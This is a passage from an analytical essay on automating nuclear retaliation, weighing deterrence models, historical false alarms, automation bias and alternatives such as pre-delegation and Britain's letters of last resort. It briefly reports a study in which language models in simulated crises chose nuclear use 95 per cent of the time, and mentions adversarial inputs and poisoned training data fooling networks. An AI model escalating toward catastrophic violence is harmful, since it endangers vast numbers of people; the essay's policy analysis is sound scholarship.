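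Pre-delegating launch authority to officers could solve this without a machine, but a ruler who fears a coup may not want them to have that power. Horowitz argues that rulers who distrust their own soldiers may come to see algorithms as a way to keep nuclear decisions in fewer hands, because anyone between the ruler and the launch might disobey. He adds that they may hesitate at first because they also dislike delegating to machines. But a machine that acts only after the ruler's death takes away less of his power than a general who could launch while he is alive.

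A weaker state may also fear missing an attack more than it fears a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues found that in the late 2010s, American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more that their sensors would miss a surprise attack. China was investing in AI partly for that reason.

The weaker state's task is easier in one respect, because it doesn't need software to match its response to the attack. Lowther and McGiffin's design depends on a library of responses for different attacks, and on a network of warning satellites and radars that a small nuclear state may not have. For a state with fifty warheads, the only serious response to an attempt to disarm it is to fire whatever is left at the attacker's cities. It still needs reliable proof that the attack has happened, but it can wait for that proof if some of its weapons can survive.

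### What would tempt a state to automate

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect most leaders to be reluctant to automate nuclear use, but describe three situations that could tempt them. A state may fear that a stronger nuclear power will kill its leaders, and automate so that it can retaliate faster. It may fear that a conventional war fought at the speed of AI would defeat it before its leaders could react. Or it may have weaker conventional forces, or already be losing a war, and turn to nuclear threats to get what it cannot win with those forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

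A single government can have more than one of these motives, but they require different triggers. To deter a nuclear decapitation strike, a state can set its system to fire only after nuclear explosions. To stop a winning army, it needs a system that fires when enemy troops cross a line or when an ally of the enemy joins in. That system would start a nuclear war, and the four premises don't support this use because they assume that the other side has struck first with weapons that make retaliation believable.

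Conventional decapitation falls between the two cases. The recent US and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei involved no nuclear explosion, so a system in Tehran triggered by a nuclear detonation would not have responded. That kind of system is the safest against error, but a state that wants to deter conventional decapitation has to set a lower and riskier trigger, as the North Korean law does.

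### What AI could add to the rules of the 1980s

AI could provide better evidence of whether fixed launch conditions like Perimeter's have been met. Software that weighs many weak or conflicting signals together might distinguish an accident at one base from a nationwide attack, even after the attack had destroyed half the sensors. Horowitz and colleagues think automated processing could help operators recognise both real threats and false cues. If it did, a mistaken launch would be less likely, and an attacker would find it harder to strike unnoticed.

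Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, and Schwartz and Horowitz now think a claim to have automated nuclear launch could easily seem technically credible. But the lack of real attacks to learn from is still an obstacle to automation, even for more capable models.

Lowther and McGiffin's rule that several algorithms must agree helps only if the algorithms fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three algorithms raises a false alarm in one test out of a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together about once in a billion tests. If they have learned from the same simulated attacks, they may make the same mistakes and be wrong together almost as often as any one of them alone. The rule also makes the system more likely to miss a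 real attack. If three algorithms each recognise 95 per cent of attacks and their errors are unrelated, all three will agree on only about 86 per cent of attacks.

AI could also help the launch order reach the launchers, which was the purpose of Perimeter's command rockets. Horowitz and colleagues describe networks that repair themselves after damage or jamming, and uncrewed aircraft that stay up for long periods and relay messages if satellites fail. They call many of these ideas speculative, and a relay aircraft would not last long over a country that had lost its air defences. Even so, this is the least troubling use of AI in the chain, because the software only transmits the order, and a state could adopt it while leaving the decision to launch with people.

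Uncrewed vessels and aircraft, by contrast, would help the weapons themselves survive. A crewed submarine or bomber has to come home when its crew is tired or out of food, so a state with only a few may have most of them in port or on the ground when an attack comes. Horowitz argues that uncrewed craft able to stay out for months would make retaliation more reliable for such states. According to Horowitz and colleagues, uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours at a stretch, compared with at most 40 for crews of the American B-2 bomber. They add that with refuelling, such aircraft could stay up for several days, until the engine ran short of oil or something broke. Cheap uncrewed aircraft might suit poorer nuclear states but would be easier to shoot down.

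A nuclear-armed drone has no crew to override a malfunction or a hacker. It could also be captured. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and Iran obtained its secrets. Losing a drone with a nuclear weapon on board would have been far worse. An underwater drone may not receive the command to fire if it stays deep, but coming up to receive it makes the drone easier to find. Its owner might be tempted to program it to fire after a long period without contact, in which case a broken antenna could start a nuclear war.

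### The attacker's calculation

A simple model shows how much the order to launch matters. Let G be what the attacker would gain from the attack, and L what it would lose if at least one warhead hit it in return. If P is the chance of that happening, the attacker's expected loss is P × L, and a rational attacker holds back when

P × L > G

The chance of retaliation depends on four things:

P = c × [1 − (1 − s·d)^N]

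Here N is the number of warheads the weaker state has before the attack, s is the chance that any one of them survives, and d is the chance that a surviving warhead gets through the defences. The chance that someone or something gives the order and the launchers receive it is c. A single warhead survives and gets through with probability s·d, so the chance that all N fail is (1 − s·d)^N. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one warhead would arrive if the order went out.

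The figures below are hypothetical. The weaker state has 50 warheads, somewhat fewer than Han's lower estimate for North Korea. The attacker's defences miss 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them, so d is 0.8. The attacker's gain is worth half its possible loss, so the attacker holds back only if P is above 0.5.

| Chance that a warhead survives (s) | Chance that the order is given and received (c) | Chance of retaliation (P) | Attacker's decision |
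|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.26 | Attack |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 | Hold back |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Attack |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Attack |

A more reliable launch order reverses the attacker's decision if one warhead in twenty survives, but not if only one in two hundred does, because then there is usually nothing left to launch. With c at 0.95, the threshold is a survival chance of just under 2 per cent.

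P can never be larger than c. With c at 0.30, this state could not deter this attacker even if all its warheads survived, so more missiles or deeper tunnels would be useless until it fixed its command system. This is the best argument for automation, but it applies only where the attacker expects command to fail. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of c, so a machine the attacker doesn't believe in would not add to it.

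Automating the decision would not by itself bring c to 0.95, because the order to fire would still have to get through. Suppose the figure of 0.30 comes from a 60 per cent chance that someone with authority survives, a 70 per cent chance that this person chooses to fire, and a 70 per cent chance that the order gets through. A machine that never failed to recognise an attack would remove the first two doubts, raising c to 0.70 and P to about 0.61. That is enough to deter in this example, though by a much smaller margin than if c were 0.95. To raise c further, the state would also have to strengthen its communications.

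In the model, the attacker keeps its gain even if retaliation follows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a formula for a nuclear first strike in which the attacker collects its prize only if it escapes retaliation. Leaving aside a fixed cost in that formula, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds P/(1 − P) times the loss. That threshold is about a third of the loss when P is 0.26 and nearly five times the loss when P is 0.83. Making the prize depend on escaping retaliation doesn't change any of the four decisions in the table.

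A more serious weakness is the assumption that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. With fifty independent chances, something is likely to get through even when each chance is small. But real warheads share bases, tunnels and submarines. Suppose the fifty sit in five groups of ten, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of surviving as a whole and is otherwise destroyed. Even with c at 0.95, P then falls from 0.83 to about 0.21, and the attack goes ahead. If one intelligence breakthrough could expose all fifty at once, P would be about 0.05. Missile defences can also work or fail as a whole, but this lowers P less. If they have a 20 per cent chance of stopping everything and otherwise stop nothing, P falls only to about 0.70.

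A state can spread its warheads over more hiding places so that losing one is less likely to mean losing others. But each launcher then needs its own link to the command, and an attacker can cut some of those links without finding the launchers. Dispersal therefore tends to make it more likely that some warheads survive but less likely that the launch order reaches them. This gives a state that hides its weapons well another reason to consider automating the order.

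## The case that automation makes war more likely

An automated system could start a war by itself, a risk that the attacker's calculation leaves out. If a machine makes retaliation nearly certain after a real attack, it does the same after anything it mistakes for one. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the scholars who give this risk the most weight as pessimists about nuclear automation, and these scholars point to past failures of warning systems.

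### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were bad, partly because of the planned Pershing II deployment (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). A siren went off and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The system reported five American intercontinental missiles and gave the warning its highest confidence rating.

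Petrov was handling phones and intercoms while another officer shouted at him to stay calm, according to a press account kept by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He was struck by how few missiles there were. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he explained. He reported a malfunction, then had to wait about 23 minutes, until the missiles would have landed, to be sure he was right.

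Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, attributes the alarm to sunlight. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, which was meant to make a rising missile stand out against black space and to reduce reflections from clouds and snow. That night, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The system had been in service for only about a year, and this may have been the first time this had happened. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a backup satellite in a different orbit the following year, which gave it a second angle on the same fields.

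Chatham House, the British policy institute, says a warning from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command, one step short of a launch order, which is a narrower claim than the popular one that he saved the world. Podvig argues on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), that Moscow would not have fired on such an alarm, because its posture was to retaliate only after an attack. If he is right, that posture was a second safeguard behind Petrov, and a machine set to launch on warning would have removed both.

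Petrov's reasoning worked only because the false attack was small. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at two national command posts had shown a full-scale Soviet strike. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display during a test, and the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, is a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

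The Pentagon built a separate training facility to prevent a repeat. Seven months later a different fault caused another alarm, which Podvig has reconstructed minute by minute for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but one command post's display later showed 2,020 missiles, and another's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. By then every command post was convinced that the data were false, but a duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The incident lasted 33 minutes. A faulty chip costing less than half a dollar had caused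 it by putting 2s in place of zeros in a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines.

During one of these alarms, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the time, three in the morning, fits June 1980 better.

A simple rule requiring both satellites and radars to show an attack would have kept a machine from launching in 1979 or 1980. The officers of June 1980 had the same evidence and still took half an hour to stand down. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because operators tend to follow their checklists even when the situation makes no sense. The record is therefore stronger evidence that each fault takes a form nobody had planned for, and that repairing one does little to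 prevent the next, than that people reliably correct machines' errors.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

States test missiles often, so engineers have real examples for training software to recognise a launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice that a sensor is behaving oddly. Northrop Grumman has worked on a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Tools like these might have identified the reflections of 1983 as a false alarm.

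Recognising an attack is a different problem, because there are no real ones to learn from. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It looked to them like an American submarine missile, launched to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The radars had tracked it correctly, but people had misjudged its purpose.

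Simulated attacks reflect what their designers believe a real attack would look like. Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that the Americans would open with a massive strike, and that belief helped him dismiss a warning of five missiles as a false alarm. A small state can't safely rely on the same belief, because five missiles might be enough to kill its leaders and cut its communications.

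The inputs can also be biased before they reach any computer. In 1981 the KGB began a programme called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It gave officers abroad lists of warning signs, such as lights burning late in government offices, and a computer model helped Moscow judge how the balance of power was shifting. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

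Better software would not have helped much, because the error was in the questions Moscow asked. Comparing reports from different capitals would not have exposed the error, since every office was working from much the same list of questions. Leaders would use this kind of evidence to decide when to switch on an automated retaliation system, even if the system itself used only the detection of nuclear explosions to decide when to fire.

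Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, expects a modern version of the same problem. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls automated launch authority one of the gravest risks, but thinks it is well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI in the many systems around nuclear command, such as surveillance sensors, intelligence analysis and conventional weapons. A small error in one model could grow as it passed to the next, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped their information, which would give them false confidence in it. He thinks the danger of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweighs the benefits. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, but errors can spread between connected systems even if each one works well.

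### Trusting the machine too much

In a semi-automatic system, the last safeguard is a person, and automation bias can weaken it. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that people had the final say over firing in both cases but believed the wrong signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

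Training people to be sceptical may not be enough. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted one anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been other evidence when there was none. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that AI systems often project confidence when they are wrong. The Soviet system of 1983, which used much simpler technology, also projected confidence when it was wrong.

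Full automation removes this bias at the moment of launch only by removing the person who might have resisted it. Horowitz told Field that one risk is a future Petrov who doesn't use his judgement, and another is "that there is no Petrov". The bias can still affect earlier decisions, including whether to switch the machine on and whether to switch it off if it behaves strangely.

### False, missing and planted data

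In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, based much of his reply to Lowther and McGiffin on the quality of wartime data. They had mentioned a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, and O'Brien answered that a Go player can always see every stone. Before a nuclear crisis, an enemy has every reason to flood the other side's sensors with misleading data. Once fighting starts, it will attack the satellites and communication lines the machine depends on. Engineers could make the machine tolerate such losses, but O'Brien asked how it would then do the job any better than the people it replaced.

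He also rejected the claim that new Russian weapons had changed the strategic situation. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives a president more time. Submarines with cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien did want AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the same Soviet ship loading near a nuclear warhead store and unloading in Cuba, but its analysts didn't connect them until the following January.

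O'Brien's confidence about the threat depends on American geography and submarines, which a small state does not have. His point about data applies more strongly to a small state, because it has fewer sensors to lose.

An enemy could also deceive the software without destroying anything. Horowitz and colleagues describe crafting inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, and tampering with training data so that the network learns the wrong patterns. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* ranks attacks that exploit trust in data as the kind of hacking that poses the greatest risk of escalation. It adds that a centralised network is cheap and efficient, but an attacker can disable it by hitting a few points. A network with many redundant paths is harder to disable, but if it shares parts with conventional forces, its complexity makes an accidental launch more likely.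 Keeping the redundant network separate avoids this but costs the most.

A stronger state has little reason to trick a dead hand into firing at it. It would rather disable the system, although a clumsy attempt might look like the start of an attack. A third party, however, might want the two states to fight. Strategists call a war provoked this way a catalytic war. During the Cold War, they feared that a small nuclear power might set the superpowers against each other and stay unharmed. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI and hacking could let even groups without nuclear weapons start such a war, for example by feeding false signals into early-warning satellites and radars.

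In Johnson's milder, real example, a website falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fiction, and the matter ended there. A machine that launches on warning would leave no time for a denial. To trigger a machine that waits for detonations, the third party would need a nuclear weapon, and it would also have to cut the leadership's communications or strike when they were already down.

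### What players did when their command was vulnerable

If leaders learned that an enemy could cut their link to their nuclear weapons, they might strike first, hold back or automate. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The teams planned for a crisis in which the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed a region. Most then planned for a worse crisis in which the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

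The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in one group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Teams in another learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group faced both conditions, and the control group faced neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second. Those that did included 21 per cent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon and 11 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were also vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, so vulnerability by itself did not lead to a first strike. Among players whose teams were only vulnerable, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said their vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

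But many vulnerable teams tried to fix the problem by delegating or automating launch authority. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another told its commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. A third would announce that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

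The article gives no count of the teams that made such choices. The two states were equals, no live opponent responded to the plans, and only about 16 per cent of players had nuclear expertise. The results also offer some support for automation. Of the 43 teams that wrote about attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second crisis, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system. Players were bolder because they were confident they could disable that system, and a dead hand is meant to remove that confidence.

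*Algorithmic Stability* found less effect from technology in crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and a rival's level of AI made no observable difference to their strategy. However, the games varied the rival's use of AI across its whole national security system, which is much broader than automatic launch.

### How often an alarm would be real

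Even very good sensors produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a million on any given day. The sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

In ten million days there would be about ten attacks and a hundred false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

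An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second sign accompanies it. Suppose the second sign appears in every real attack but in only one of every 1,000 false alarms. Requiring both signs would cut the expected number of false alarms from 100 to 0.1 while keeping all the real ones, so an alarm with both signs would be real about 99 per cent of the time.

As with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms, this works only if the two signs fail independently, and they often don't. In June 1980 a single chip put false missiles on the screens of three command posts. In 1979 the simulated attack spread widely through the American command network because of the warning system's design, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. An enemy who can fake one sign will also try to fake the other. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that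 produces both signs, an alarm with both is real only about half the time.

One false alarm in 100,000 days, or about 270 years, is also a generous assumption. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers and communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year. Operators dismissed most of these errors at once. But if serious false alarms happened once a year, a single alarm would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, and a second independent sign would raise that chance only to about 27 per cent.

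### Weighing prevented attacks against accidental wars

Automation does more good than harm only if

attacks prevented × harm of each attack > accidental wars added × harm of each accidental war

If the machine would deter half of the attacks in the first example and fires whenever its conditions are met, the results depend almost entirely on the trigger.

| What the machine needs before it fires | Average time between false launches | Accidental wars per attack prevented |
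|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 270 years | 20 |
| Two independent signs | 270,000 years | 0.02 |
| Two signs, with a shared cause in one false alarm out of ten | 2,700 years | 2 |

An accidental launch would probably do more harm than a disarming attack on the weaker state. A disarming attack might fall mainly on that state's forces and leaders, whereas an accidental launch would hit the stronger state's cities and leave it able to retaliate with its whole arsenal. The weaker state's government might see little difference if it cares only about its own people, since it expects to be destroyed either way. Everyone else would want automation to prevent far more attacks than it causes accidents.

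Successful deterrence also makes any launch by the machine more likely to be a mistake, because real attacks become rarer.

### Arming the system only in a crisis

Defenders of automation can answer that nobody should build the machine in the first row of the table. A cautious design would follow Perimeter, which stays off in peacetime and needs both nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership before it acts. No nuclear weapon exploded in any of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995, so none of them would have set it off. A machine that is on for only ten days a year also has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Alarms are also more likely to be real in a crisis. If the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000, the probability that the single alarm is real rises from 9 per cent to 99 per cent.

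This is a good reply to the historical record, but it is less convincing about the conditions in which the machine would be on. False alarms should also be more common in a crisis, when forces are moving, hackers are active and sensors may be under attack. If they too rise to one in 1,000 days, the 99 per cent falls to about 50 per cent. Low tension helped officers doubt the warning in 1979. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if relations had been worse or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time.

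Explosion sensors are more reliable than missile warnings, but they can also leave doubt. In September 1979 an American satellite over the southern ocean recorded the kind of double flash that a nuclear explosion makes, and experts have argued ever since about whether a nuclear explosion caused it. An explosion on a country's own territory would be much easier to confirm.

In a conventional war, though, Perimeter's conditions would no longer be independent safeguards. Leaders would already have switched the system on, and bombs or hackers might have cut their communications. The only remaining condition would be a nuclear explosion, and a single one from an accident, a third party or a limited strike could be enough to trigger retaliation.

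Designers could require several explosions in widely separated places before the machine retaliates. That would rule out most accidents and most third-party attacks, but a decapitation strike might use only one or two weapons, and the machine would then fail to respond to the attack it was built to deter. Horowitz and colleagues discuss the general problem, the "always-never dilemma", which is that nuclear weapons must always be ready to fire when leaders order it and must never fire otherwise. Sagan thought it effectively impossible to guarantee both.

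Leaders would also have to recognise a crisis correctly. Soviet leaders who trusted VRYAN's reports might have kept such a machine on for much of 1983. If leaders waited too long to turn it on, it would be off when a surprise attack came. They might not choose a cautious trigger, either. The players in the war games faced only hours of imaginary pressure, and one team still wanted its weapons to be free to fire if it lost the war.

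## The case for survivable forces and human decisions

Some strategists think a state with secure forces does not need an automated trigger. If some of its weapons are sure to survive an attack, and the launch order can reach them by more than one route, an attacker already expects retaliation. The leaders or their successors can also take hours or days to find out what happened. In the earlier example of a state with 50 warheads, suppose there is already a 95 per cent chance that someone gives the launch order and the crews receive it. Even a flawless machine could then raise the chance of retaliation by only about four percentage points, while adding the risk of an accidental launch.

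### Horowitz's theory of trust in machines

Horowitz has a theory of when states will accept that risk anyway, based on the difference between how well people think a technology works and how well it actually works. As that difference changes, he expects the use of AI in nuclear forces to pass through three stages: an automation bias period, a trust gap and calibration.

During the automation bias period, people trust the technology more than it deserves. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which some people did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others did it without one. The people with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its advice even when their training and completely reliable indicators contradicted it. This period is the most dangerous for nuclear forces because a military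 might let software judge missile warnings before the software is good enough, or take risks in a crisis because it overrates its AI surveillance.

A trust gap opens if the technology keeps improving after accidents and disappointments have made people distrust it. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders and repeaters worked well, and this probably hurt their army. The nuclear equivalent would be a false alarm that better software could have caught if people had trusted it. With enough experience, people reach calibration, when their trust matches the technology's performance and mistakes from too much or too little trust are least likely.

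Horowitz allows for exceptions, such as DVD players, which improved steadily while expectations rose with them. A bad accident can also send people back to distrust. A little too much distrust may even be useful in missile warning, because it keeps officers checking. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know little about AI are more likely to trust it too much, so training might reduce the danger even early on.

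On this theory, the risk is greatest when military AI is good enough to attract enthusiasm but still has serious safety problems. Very slow progress could be fairly safe because militaries won't deploy software that is obviously not ready. Very fast progress could be too, because the software may be reliable by the time they deploy it. AI is now improving very quickly, which may shorten the dangerous period, but warning software would still have no real attacks to learn from.

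How much risk a state accepts also depends on how sure it is that it could retaliate without AI. A confident state can keep its old procedures until the technology is proven, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first hour may adopt the software while people still overrate it. Horowitz therefore predicts that, all else being equal, states more confident in their second strike will be less likely to adopt dangerous automation. American choices fit this prediction. In 2016, while the B-21 bomber was in development, General Robin Rand, who was in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces, said he wanted it to have a crew, particularly for nuclear missions, because he liked "the man in the loop."

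Russia fits the theory less well. It has thousands of warheads, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers, yet it has gone further towards automation than any other nuclear power. Horowitz suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But this doesn't explain Perimeter, which Soviet engineers designed when the Soviet army was so strong that NATO feared it could overrun western Europe. Soviet leaders doubted that they would live to give the order to retaliate. The theory would predict better if it separated confidence in the weapons from confidence in the command, because a state can have much more of one than the other.

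Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to test the theory, since militaries have barely begun to use AI in nuclear forces. People's judgement of the risk will also depend on why they think the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. Those who credit luck will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training may think the risk manageable.

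### Singer's argument that leaders will keep the decision

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is more optimistic, arguing that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, was responding to studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. He thinks we can learn little about real wars from such results because no leader would put a model in that position.

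His main reason is political. Whether to use nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and politicians are usually confident in their own judgement. In a democracy, even proposing to delegate the decision could end a politician's career. Only 3 per cent of Americans believe people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

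AI is also less useful militarily for nuclear strikes than for fast conventional fighting, where armed forces want it to help find moving targets, hit them and check the result, over and over. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners usually choose them in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is useful evidence, but a government might well keep its most sensitive command projects out of published tenders. Choosing targets in advance also makes automation easier, because a machine then only has to decide whether to fire.

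Singer thinks AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war by leading people to make bad decisions. It can feed an arms race, help governments deceive each other and guide missiles that are hard to detect. Hypersonic gliders may leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. Lowther and McGiffin proposed a dead hand because of the same shortage of time. Singer would instead limit the missiles, which he considers more useful than "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

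### The leader who expects to die first

Both arguments are weakest for a state with a few dozen warheads and a leader who expects to be the first target. Horowitz's theory predicts that such a state will be tempted to automate retaliation. Horowitz is somewhat reassured that armed forces want weapons that work, like to have full control over them, and increasingly understand how algorithms fail. But this is less reassuring if officers believe that the alternative to automation is no retaliation at all.

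Horowitz and his colleagues have suggested that a larger arsenal or better launchers might reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, an arms control agreement that kept North Korea's force small and vulnerable could make automation more attractive to Kim Jong Un.

Singer's political argument assumes that the leader is alive to decide. A machine that fires only after nuclear explosions have occurred and the leadership has gone silent takes away no decision the leader could still have made. It may even appeal to the vanity Singer describes, because the leader's will would be carried out after death. A commenter on Singer's article raised the related objection that Perimeter is a precedent for automating a second strike. Public outcry is also a weak safeguard in a dictatorship like North Korea, whose law already provides for an automatic strike.

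The argument is much stronger against automatic launch on warning. Few rulers would want a system that takes the decision away from a living leader in the middle of a crisis and could commit the country to a nuclear war the leader would have avoided.

### Other ways to make sure of the order

A state that fears decapitation can make retaliation more certain without letting a machine decide whether to launch. Each method has a drawback, usually that it weakens the leader's control over the weapons.

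| Measure | What it protects | Cost in control | Main accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines on patrol | The weapons and a crew to fire them | A distant crew holds armed missiles | A collision, or a crew that mistakes silence for war |
| Dispersed mobile launchers | The weapons | Many crews hold warheads | Theft, a road accident or lost contact |
| Hardened communications | The path of the order | Very little | A false or garbled message |
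| Pre-delegation | Someone with authority to fire | Officers can start a nuclear war | An isolated officer misjudges events |
| Sealed orders | The leader's own decision | A commander decides when to open them | A breakdown in communications that looks like defeat |
| Automatic launch after detonations | Authority and the decision to fire | Nobody can refuse | An accident or limited strike that meets the conditions |

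Submarines solve the most problems at once, if the enemy can't find them. But a state usually needs three or four to keep one at sea all the time, because the others are in repair, in training or on their way to and from patrol. A small, poor state may manage only occasional patrols, so an enemy could wait to attack until no submarine is at sea. Patrols can also lead to accidents. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both able to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

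Mobile launchers are cheaper, and an attacker has to find all of them at about the same time. Horowitz notes that even an attacker who locates a launcher must pass on its position and get a weapon there before it moves. But crews need warheads to be ready to fire, which creates more places where someone could steal a warhead or a truck carrying one could crash. A government can reduce that danger by keeping the warheads in storage until a crisis, but then an attack on the storage sites could disarm the country.

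Hardened communications are the safest purchase because they carry only orders given by a person. A weaker state could copy Perimeter's buried antennas and command rockets but leave out the trigger. It would need strong authentication so that nobody could forge an order or send a real one by mistake.

#### Britain's letters of last resort

Sealed orders let leaders decide in advance what should happen after their death. Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the checks a commander would make first, which reportedly include listening for BBC Radio 4.

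The contents of Britain's letters of last resort are secret. A prime minister can reportedly order the submarine's commander to retaliate, order him not to, leave it to his judgement, or tell him to put the submarine under an ally's command. An attacker therefore can't be sure that killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation, and Britain doesn't have to commit to retaliating. This threat is weaker than that of automated retaliation, but the commander can wait for days and listen for any sign that the government survives.

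The submarine's commander can wait to open the letter only while the submarine stays hidden. A commander in a bunker whose missiles may survive only an hour would have to open it much sooner. The system also requires a crew that can fire without a code from home, as British crews reportedly can. A dictator who fears his officers might find that harder to accept than the cost of the submarine.

#### How close pre-delegation comes to a machine

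Pre-delegation gives the same power to officers on land. The earlier example of the attacker's calculation allows a rough comparison. In that example, the leader had a 60 per cent chance of surviving and a 70 per cent chance of then choosing to fire, and the order had a 70 per cent chance of getting through. The attacker would hold back only if the chance of retaliation was above 50 per cent. The chance of retaliation was about 26 per cent without a machine and 61 per cent with one.

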